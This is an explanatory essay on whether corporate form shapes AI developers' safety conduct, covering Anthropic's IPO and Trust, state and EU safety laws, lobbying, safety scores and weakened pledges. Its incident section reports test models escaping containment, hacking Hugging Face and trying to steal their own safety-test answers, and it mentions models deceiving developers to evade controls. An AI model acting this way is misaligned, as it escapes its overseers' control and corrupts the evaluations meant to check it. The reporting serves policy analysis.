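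The founders have little need to please investors to stay in charge. Together the seven own roughly 10% of the company. Each has about 240 million Class A shares and has pledged to give away 80%. Anthropic (2026) priced the offering at $83 a share on 18 November 2026. At that price each founder's shares were worth about $20 billion, and a founder who kept the pledge would have about $4 billion left. If all seven kept it, they would own about 2% of the company and still cast 50.1% of the general vote.

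Anthropic also put about 5% of its shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price, into a fund for public benefit. The fund's future gifts depend on the share price, as the OpenAI Foundation's grants do.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the Trust's right to choose most of the directors never expires, but that the prospectus denies it any authority over strategy or daily management. Trustees can only choose directors who might block a model's release, whereas OpenAI's safety committee can halt one directly. If Mowshowitz is right that founders and employees acting together can overrule the Trust, the people best placed to remove this safeguard are also those with the most shares to sell.

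In October 2026, the Trust had one empty seat and four trustees: the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. The criticism has some force, because a trustee who cannot judge a safety dispute will probably rely on the executives' account of it. But trustees with established careers elsewhere have less reason to fear falling out with Anthropic.

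#### Where pressure could still come from

Investors can influence a company without outvoting its founders. In October 2026, Mowshowitz put Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about six times the $131 billion it had on hand. The company must keep its revenue growing quickly to meet those contracts. If it delayed a model for safety reasons, suppliers would still expect payment. A nonprofit with the same commitments would face just as much pressure.

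Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as playing down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and as treating slower development as something the whole industry would have to do together. Prospectuses are sales documents that lawyers write to prevent lawsuits, so this one may understate what the founders would do. It still sets investors' expectations, and a board that later chose to slow down without the rest of the industry would have to explain the change.

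Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, thinks the real test will come when the public benefit is costly, for example if customers moved to Chinese models with fewer safeguards (*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Associated Press via ABC News, 2026). Few PBCs have faced such a test as listed companies. Those that have listed, such as the eyewear seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller than Anthropic and sell products that can do much less harm.

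### The argument that companies drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of listed companies to drop their social commitments over time. They do not assume that shareholders are selfish.

Suppose a careful company's shares are worth $100, and a bidder who plans to skip safety work offers $110. A shareholder with 100 shares would gain $1,000 by selling. She would pay $5,000 to prevent the resulting harm if the decision were hers alone. But there is perhaps a one in 10,000 chance that her shares will decide whether the bid succeeds, so the harm counts for only 50 cents in her decision. She sells, and so does everyone else, even if all of them would have preferred the bid to fail. Directors who foresee this skip the safety work themselves, so that no bidder can offer more by skipping it. Many directors also believe, wrongly in Hart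 and Zingales's view, that the law requires them to maximise profit.

Dafny and Dranove's evidence on for-profit management of hospitals fits this argument quite well, although the hospitals had no shareholders to win over and their boards chose the new managers.

Hart and Zingales suggest that a company can keep power away from scattered shareholders by writing its commitments into its charter, giving some shares more votes than others, or handing the board to a body like a charitable foundation. Anthropic has done some version of all three. No hostile bidder could take it over, because the founders could outvote everyone else on a sale and the Trust can elect most of the board.

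The PBC form also gives directors more freedom in responding to a takeover offer. The law professor Stavros Gadinis told the Associated Press that Twitter's directors had to accept Musk's very high offer even if they thought he would run the site badly. If Twitter had been a PBC, its directors could have weighed the public's interest against the price.

The *Harvard Law Review* chapter argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have guarded against the wrong people. AI developers need scarce researchers and enormous computing power, and young companies pay for both partly in shares. The chapter calls the resulting employee and supplier shareholders "superstakeholders", because they want the share price to rise and can cripple the company by leaving. If 700 researchers leave, they can take the company's knowledge to a rival, whereas a dispersed shareholder who disagrees with the board can only sell.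 The chapter predicts that OpenAI and Anthropic will probably drift towards putting profit first despite their structures.

The best evidence of this pressure comes from OpenAI in 2023. The nonprofit had no shareholders and its board had complete legal control, but pressure from staff and Microsoft, its main supplier of computing power, led the board to reinstate Sam Altman within five days of firing him. Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers. The chapter appeared before the 2025 restructuring, which removed the cap on returns, as staff and investors had wanted.

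Staff can also push back against the pursuit of profit. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a company that they said would put more weight on safety, and former OpenAI employees were among those who asked the attorneys general to keep the nonprofit in control. Shares give employees a financial motive to favour growth, but people who choose to work at a developer with a strong safety mission may also be more willing to resist it. The balance depends partly on whom the company hires, and hiring thousands of people for a fast-growing business probably weakens that willingness.

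### Designing forms that resist drift

The reply to the drift argument is that founders can build better structures than the ones it describes. Europe has many more foundation-controlled companies, and the chapter reports that researchers have found them fairly profitable and able to keep to their missions. It seems to help if the foundation's directors are separate from the company's managers, so that the managers don't win them over, and if the directors feel like owners.

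OpenAI met the first condition poorly when it restructured, because its two boards had almost the same members. Anthropic's trustees are separate from management, but according to the chapter, people who serve one-year terms may not think like owners. Trustees choose their successors, so a trustee can serve longer than a year, but two had left and not been replaced when the chapter appeared.

The chapter also considers how to pay employees and suppliers without turning them against the mission. A developer could award employees more shares if it met safety goals over three years and fewer if it had serious accidents. The chapter suggests having an outside body like Anthropic's Trust judge whether the company met the goals, because a board that had drifted from the mission could set easy targets. The larger difficulty is that three years, though long enough to notice a security breach, may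 be too short to reveal a dangerous flaw in how developers train their most advanced models.

A developer could instead raise money through debt that penalizes it for abandoning its mission. The chapter describes bonds that a company does not have to repay if it meets its social goals. Suppose a developer sold $10 billion of these bonds and promised to let outside evaluators test every model before release. If it broke the promise, it would owe $10 billion, which is 10,000 times California's maximum fine for one violation. A related design is low-interest debt that converts into shares if the founders abandon the mission. The conversion would reduce the value of existing shares.

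These bonds would give shareholders and staff a financial reason to defend the safety work. But buyers would lose their money whenever the developer behaved well, so only people willing to donate the money would buy them. Donors did not give OpenAI enough even in 2019, and developers now need far more.

Voluntary structures also depend on founders who want the restraint, and employees and investors who think the dangers are exaggerated can go to a developer without such a structure. The chapter therefore concludes that people who believe AI poses serious risks should not leave the problem to private arrangements.

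After 1992, unused room to upcode no longer predicted for-profit takeovers of hospital management. Federal investigators were cracking down on health-care fraud at the time. Between 1992 and 1995, the FBI nearly tripled the number of agents who worked only on health cases. Dafny and Dranove did not test the effect of the crackdown separately, but the timing fits the idea that investors had less reason to take over a scrupulous hospital once upcoding had become dangerous. Similarly, a rule that required the same safety tests from every AI developer would reduce what investors could gain by replacing a careful board.

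## How AI developers have responded to the same rules

Three US states and the European Union now place similar safety duties on the largest AI developers, whatever their legal form. Researchers can therefore compare developers as they have compared hospitals under Medicare, though far less reliably, because there are so few developers and the first of the state laws took effect only in January 2026. Most of the evidence so far concerns the positions developers took while legislators were writing the rules, and whether developers kept their voluntary promises.

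### What the rules require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act share most of their wording (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025; New York State Legislature, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). Both laws cover anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and put the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The EU's rules come from the AI Act and a code of practice that developers can sign to show they comply with the Act.

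| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 |
| Models under the strictest duties | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Safety framework | Publish it, follow it and review it yearly | Publish it, follow it and review it yearly | Follow it and publish at least a summary |
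| Report on a new model | Publish a summary of the risk tests and results | Publish a summary of the risk tests and results | Send a report to the EU's AI Office |
| Serious incident | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside evaluators | State how far they took part | State how far they took part | Use them, with exceptions |
| Staff who raise concerns | Protected | No provision | Protected |

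A safety framework sets out how a developer tests for catastrophic risks and what it will do if a model proves dangerous. The states mostly leave its content to the developer. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) use the title of their paper, *Trust but Verify*, to describe the logic of SB 53. The state trusts companies to design their own precautions, because they have most of the expertise, and gives public bodies some power to check their claims. Two people who worked on that study have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, also calls compulsory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

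Illinois went further in 2026. Its law, SB 315, requires outside evaluation, which legislators had removed from both the California and New York bills, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of the laws by CSIS, another think tank.

None of these laws mentions nonprofits or PBCs. New York's law applies to any "person", including companies, partnerships and any other nongovernmental organisation, and exempts only universities doing academic research and a state-backed research consortium. Both states count the revenue of a developer's affiliates, meaning any organisation that controls it, is controlled by it or shares its owner. A charity therefore can't avoid the heavier duties by moving its business into a subsidiary. Corporate structure can still affect which duties apply, since a laboratory with $100 million in revenue would face only the lighter ones if it were independent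 but the full set if a company like SpaceX owned it.

New York also makes large developers pay for the office that supervises them. If that office cost $10 million a year and five developers split the cost equally, each would pay $2 million, twice the maximum fine for a first violation.

#### Federal law and state law

Congress has not overridden state AI laws. *紐約AI監管開第一槍* (張, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, found no federal law that set general rules for private AI systems as of 4 November 2026. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws and dropped it. That December, President Trump signed an executive order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal funding from states with burdensome ones. The order cannot cancel a state law by itself, since that takes Congress or a court.

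Two draft bills in Congress would override state AI laws. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a House draft from June, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from September. The Senate draft would also give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, so it could be stricter than the state laws it replaced. SB 53 already yields to any federal law that overrides it, and it lets California accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) thinks it is unclear whether that option would protect the state laws from a federal challenge.

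The federal government has relied mostly on voluntary arrangements. CSIS reports that it tests models before release under agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, so two PBCs and three ordinary companies have accepted the same or similar terms. But on 12 June 2026 it used export controls to block people who are not US citizens from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, after Mythos proved able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities without help.

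### Which developers supported the rules

| Developer and form | SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | SB 53 before it passed (2025) | RAISE Act | EU code when it opened (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, PBC | Cautious support after amendments | Endorsed | Opposed, then supported | Signed all |
| OpenAI, capped-profit company until October 2025, then PBC | Opposed | Lobbied against | Opposed, then supported | Signed all |
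| Google, ordinary company | Opposed | Did not endorse | Opposed, then supported | Signed all |
| Meta, ordinary company | Opposed | Did not endorse | Opposed, then supported | Refused |
| xAI, ordinary company | Musk supported | Did not endorse | No prominent position | Signed the safety chapter only |
| Mistral AI, ordinary company | No prominent position | No prominent position | No prominent position | Signed all |
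| Alibaba, ordinary company | No prominent position | No prominent position | No prominent position | Did not sign |

The RAISE column relies on 張, who reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta lobbied against the bill for a year and declared their support about a month after the governor signed it. By then, legislators had cut the fines and removed the requirement for outside audits. OpenAI and Anthropic told *The New York Times* that it was good for two large states to have similar laws. That is a reason to welcome a second law that copies the first, but it is weak evidence of whether a company wanted either.

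California's law changed in the same way. SB 1047 would have imposed duties on computing providers as well as developers, and required developers to be able to fully shut down a dangerous model. CSIS found that no later state bill it examined included this "kill switch". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recounts that after the veto, legislators in several states turned from liability to transparency. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that the technology industry then lobbied successfully to weaken SB 53 too. The laws that passed require developers to do roughly what the leading ones already did. SB 53's opening findings state that the major developers had adopted safety frameworks voluntarily.

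The American rules are a poor test of how legal form affects an AI developer's response to regulation. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI had all published a safety framework before SB 53 took effect, so complying took each of them little extra work. The charity-care minimum in Illinois was a poor test for the same reason, since most nonprofit hospitals already gave more than it required.

The European code was more demanding, and the ordinary companies were divided over it. Google and Mistral signed all three chapters, on transparency, copyright and safety. xAI signed only the safety chapter and complained that other parts would harm innovation. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. The refusal is lawful, but the Act still binds Meta, so the company has to show by other means that it complies.

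#### Money and lawsuits

Political spending shows more clearly what developers want, because it costs them money. In 2025 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave $25 million of their own money to Leading the Future, a political committee that backs candidates who favour light, national AI rules. The committee campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta put tens of millions of dollars of company money into its own committees, which support state candidates friendly to the industry. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

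Anthropic, a PBC, spent company money in favour of regulation, and Meta, an ordinary company, spent company money against it. The president of OpenAI, also a PBC, spent personal money on the same side as Meta. Legal form would have predicted the sides Anthropic and Meta took, but not OpenAI's, if its president's spending reflects the company's views.

Developers have mostly not challenged the frontier safety laws in court, possibly because fines of $1 million are too small to justify a suit. The best-known suit by a developer against a state AI rule, which xAI filed at the end of 2025, concerns a different California law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

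### The incidents that tested the laws

The first public allegation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The framework required special safeguards to keep any model that posed a high cybersecurity risk from deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI rated this model high-risk and, according to the Midas Project, released it without those safeguards.

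OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", but pointed to the safety report published with the model, which said the extra safeguards applied only to models that combined high cybersecurity risk with the ability to act alone for long periods. OpenAI may well have meant this all along, but it wrote the rule, judged the model against it and clarified the rule in the same report that announced the result.

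#### The Hugging Face hack

In July 2026 two models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) wrote to OpenAI that the intrusion involved more than 17,000 separate actions over several days, and that the agent was trying to steal the answers to its own safety test. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

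None of this triggered California's law. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state considered the incident below the reporting threshold. The text explains why. A developer must report four kinds of event:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine what it does) without permission, and a person dies or is injured.
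- A catastrophic risk materialises, which means an incident on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour.

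OpenAI itself disclosed the hack. It had lost control of its models, but nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. Only the last of the four categories of reportable incident could arguably apply, and the developer is the first to judge whether it does. New York copied the four definitions almost word for word, so its shorter 72-hour reporting deadline would have made no difference.

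A month later OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, the law it had lobbied against. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major developer to ask for changes to the law. Fortune (2026) quotes no promise that would have been a large burden on OpenAI, and reports an expert's view that the request could also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors, and reassure regulators and investors after the hack. The change is more than a gesture, because it would cover an incident like OpenAI's own. But OpenAI had already started rewriting its internal safety rules because of that incident, so the extra cost to it would be small.

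State officials acted without waiting for a new law. A group of attorneys general demanded answers from OpenAI about the hack, which they said showed a failure to test responsibly (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Republican attorneys general also told the company to keep its documents, a usual step before a lawsuit (Fox Business, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*). Eight states sued in October on the consumer-protection grounds described earlier.

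New York opened registration under its RAISE Act on 10 November (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). A week later, its attorney general announced a unit to enforce the Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). A new research centre at a state university, with more than 80 researchers, will help review the companies' frameworks. California relies on an emergency-services office to receive reports, and New York's approach looks better suited to catching a developer that interprets its framework in its own favour.

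### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law, confirmed in mid-October 2026 that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives later that month and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

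The FTC can act against unfair and deceptive practices, so a developer that advertises its caution gives the agency more statements to check. The first subpoenas to become public went to the two companies with a public benefit in their charters. Their legal form probably wasn't the reason, since models from both companies had just escaped from testing and both sell some of the most widely used models. Meta had also disclosed an escape.

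Legal form also affects whether the FTC can regulate a developer. The FTC Act covers corporations that operate for their own profit or that of their members, so the agency has little authority over a genuine charity. It does have authority over a PBC, which is a for-profit company. A frontier developer that ran its whole business as a nonprofit could avoid FTC oversight and answer mainly to state attorneys general, who enforce both charity law and state consumer laws.

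### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026). OpenAI said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, but he said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

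Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the messages. A company can have good reasons to control what it shares with an evaluator, particularly about security weaknesses. But outside evaluation depends on staff speaking frankly to evaluators, and dismissing someone over how they did so will make others more careful, whatever the company intended.

SB 53 might not help in a case like this. It prohibits developers from punishing safety staff who disclose a serious danger or a breach of the law to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but it does not list outside evaluators among those recipients. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. An employee who did qualify would have a strong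 position in court. Once she showed that her disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the company would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

The OpenAI Foundation's safety and security committee could look into such a dispute independently of the company's managers.

### Independent scores

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, publishes the most regular comparison of developers' safety practices. A panel of outside experts grades companies on risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The panel uses public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. Fortune (2025) reported that only five of the eight companies answered the survey for the December 2025 edition.

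The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) covers nine companies. Most of the scores below come from eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. A score of 2 is roughly a C. The late 2025 ranks come from Fortune.

| Developer | Form | Rank, late 2025 | Rank, mid-2026 | Score, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
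| Anthropic | PBC | 1 | 1 | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | PBC | 2 | 2 | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | Ordinary company | 3 | 3 | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | Ordinary company | 6 | 4 | Passing grade |
| Z.ai (China) | Ordinary company | 5 | 5 or 6 | Passing grade |
| Alibaba | Ordinary company | 8 | 5 or 6 | Passing grade |
| xAI | Ordinary company | 4 | 7 | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek (China) | Ordinary company | 7 | 8 | 0.47 (F) |
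| Mistral AI | Ordinary company | Not graded | 9 | Below 0.47 (F) |

The best evidence in favour of the form is that the two public benefit corporations (PBCs) rank first and second in both editions of the index, but two things weaken it. The gap between OpenAI, a PBC, and Google is only 0.27 points, while the gap between Google and xAI, both ordinary companies, is 1.36, or five times as large. The 2025 editions also counted a company's structure and mandate in its governance grade, so a developer could gain marks for being a PBC with an unusual controller. This makes it partly circular to use the index to test whether that structure leads to safer conduct.

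Publishing more also raises a company's score on the index, so a developer that took good precautions but was secretive would score badly. Mistral signed the whole EU code and still came last, so either signing changed little in its first year or Mistral did work that the panel couldn't see.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also used public information, scoring 16 companies on how well they had kept the promises they made to the US government in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting their model weights. OpenAI was still a capped-profit company under a nonprofit at the time, so this result favours a legal form that no developer uses any more. But many of the other companies sell models as a small part of a much larger business, and had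 less reason to document what they did about these promises.

#### Promises that developers weakened

Developers of every legal form have gone back on earlier promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers for the 2026 index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if it became too dangerous. Anthropic, which had promoted its pledge the most, rewrote it in February 2026 so that it no longer required the company to pause alone while competitors continued. According to the Future of Life Institute, the same four companies also once banned military uses of their models but gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026.

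SB 53 lets a developer weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state can then punish the developer only for breaking the weaker commitments.

Ordinary companies have also been late in keeping promises they did not formally withdraw. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety report some weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused it of breaking commitments it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. xAI missed its own May 2025 deadline for a finished safety framework and published one that August. Such delays matter less than abandoning a pledge to pause, but even a few weeks' delay is important if the model is in use throughout.

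### Does legal form explain the record?

Legal form does not explain AI developers' conduct well. Developers with the same form do not consistently behave alike, and developers that changed form have not consistently changed their behaviour.

Google and Meta are both ordinary listed companies whose founders hold extra votes, and they earn most of their money from advertising. They took the same side on SB 1047 and the RAISE Act but split over the EU code, and only Meta has spent heavily on its own political committees to oppose state rules. Meta also climbed from sixth to fourth in the index in about seven months without changing its legal form.

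If profit-seeking made developers hostile to regulation, OpenAI's positions should have hardened after October 2025, when it changed its form and returns to its investors became unlimited. As a capped-profit company under a nonprofit, it opposed SB 1047 and lobbied against SB 53 and the RAISE Act. As a PBC, it has accepted the RAISE Act, endorsed compulsory audits in Illinois and asked California for a stronger law, but it also supported the Illinois bill to limit developers' liability and dismissed the three researchers. It kept second place in the index throughout both periods. The friendlier positions should not be credited to the new form, because the laws had already passed, the fines were small and OpenAI's models had just hacked another company. But the record is evidence against the idea that nonprofit control had made OpenAI welcome outside rules.

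The two PBCs have disagreed over most of the contested bills, and the legal scholars Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg argue that the companies' structures explain why. Their article *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) distinguishes a company that exists to carry out a social mission from one that exists to earn money for a charity. They put Anthropic in the first group because its Trust supervises the company and takes no profit. They put the restructured OpenAI in the second because its Foundation gains when the company earns more and can spend the money on good causes such as medical research.

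Eldar and Ørberg use the example of Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department in early 2026. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and lost business over it, while OpenAI reached an agreement with the department. Eldar and Ørberg think OpenAI's board can present a defence contract as income for charity, and that Anthropic's board can't make that argument.

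Eldar and Ørberg make the most careful case that structure matters, because they predict a difference between two companies with the same legal label. Their argument also fits the model of fines, in which a controller with a stake in the company gives money more weight. But the Trust had not filled the seats that would have given it a working majority, so it is hard to credit it with Anthropic's refusal. The founders were in charge, and they had also chosen the structure. If the same belief led them both to create the Trust and to refuse, it would produce the pattern that Eldar and Ørberg attribute to the Trust.

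#### Other explanations

Founders' beliefs fit much of the record. They explain why Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and why Musk backed SB 1047 when xAI was no longer a PBC, but they explain xAI's conduct since then less well. Musk has warned about AI for longer than almost any other founder, yet his company fell to seventh place in the index with a failing grade, so a founder's stated beliefs don't guarantee how the company will act either.

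A developer's customers probably also affect its response. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, which care whether a supplier is reliable and may pay more for one that looks careful. Rules that make careful suppliers easier to recognise would help it. Meta offers its AI to consumers in apps funded by advertising, and those users rarely choose an app for its safety reports.

Whether a developer releases its model weights openly also affects how hard rules are to follow. Once anyone can download a model, its developer can't monitor its use, withdraw it or add safeguards later. SB 1047's shutdown requirement and the EU code's continuing duties are therefore harder to meet for Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, which have released leading models this way, than for OpenAI or Anthropic. This could explain Meta's opposition without its legal form playing a part. Meta's rise in the index also came in the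 year it released a flagship model, Muse Spark, with closed weights. Mistral is the exception, since it releases open models and signed the code. But it had good commercial reasons to sign, as a French company that presents itself as Europe's own AI developer.

OpenAI and Anthropic lead the index even though they depend on outside investors far more than Google and Meta do. The theory of legal form would suggest the opposite, because needing capital should make them the least able to be cautious. They may lead because a company about to sell shares wants to look responsible. OpenAI made its request to California while it was preparing to list, and Anthropic filed its prospectus the same autumn. If that is the reason, some of the good behaviour could fade after the sale.

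Finally, a developer may support a rule because it hurts rivals more. The expert quoted in Fortune suspected OpenAI of this. The suspicion is least convincing where the rivals are small startups, because both state laws reserve their main duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. It is more plausible where the rivals are large. OpenAI leads the index in risk assessment, with a wider set of tests than anyone else, so a duty to test more would cost it less than it would cost xAI or Meta. Any rule modelled on the leaders' existing practice will favour the leaders in this way, so their support for it is weak evidence of a mission. This isn't a reason to reject such rules, since the developers that would pay most are those doing the least.

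The strongest evidence that legal form matters would be a developer supporting a rule that cost it more than it cost its rivals. The closest case is Anthropic's qualified support for SB 1047, which would have exposed it to liability when it was much smaller than Google or Meta, but Anthropic first asked legislators to soften the bill. It then lobbied against the RAISE Act. The safety rules it later proposed as a model for legislators were among the lightest that CSIS compared and did not require developers to secure model weights. In October 2026 representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta appeared together before New York's city council. 張 reports that none would commit to holding back a model that failed an independent safety test, and that most avoided saying whether their companies should be legally responsible for harm.
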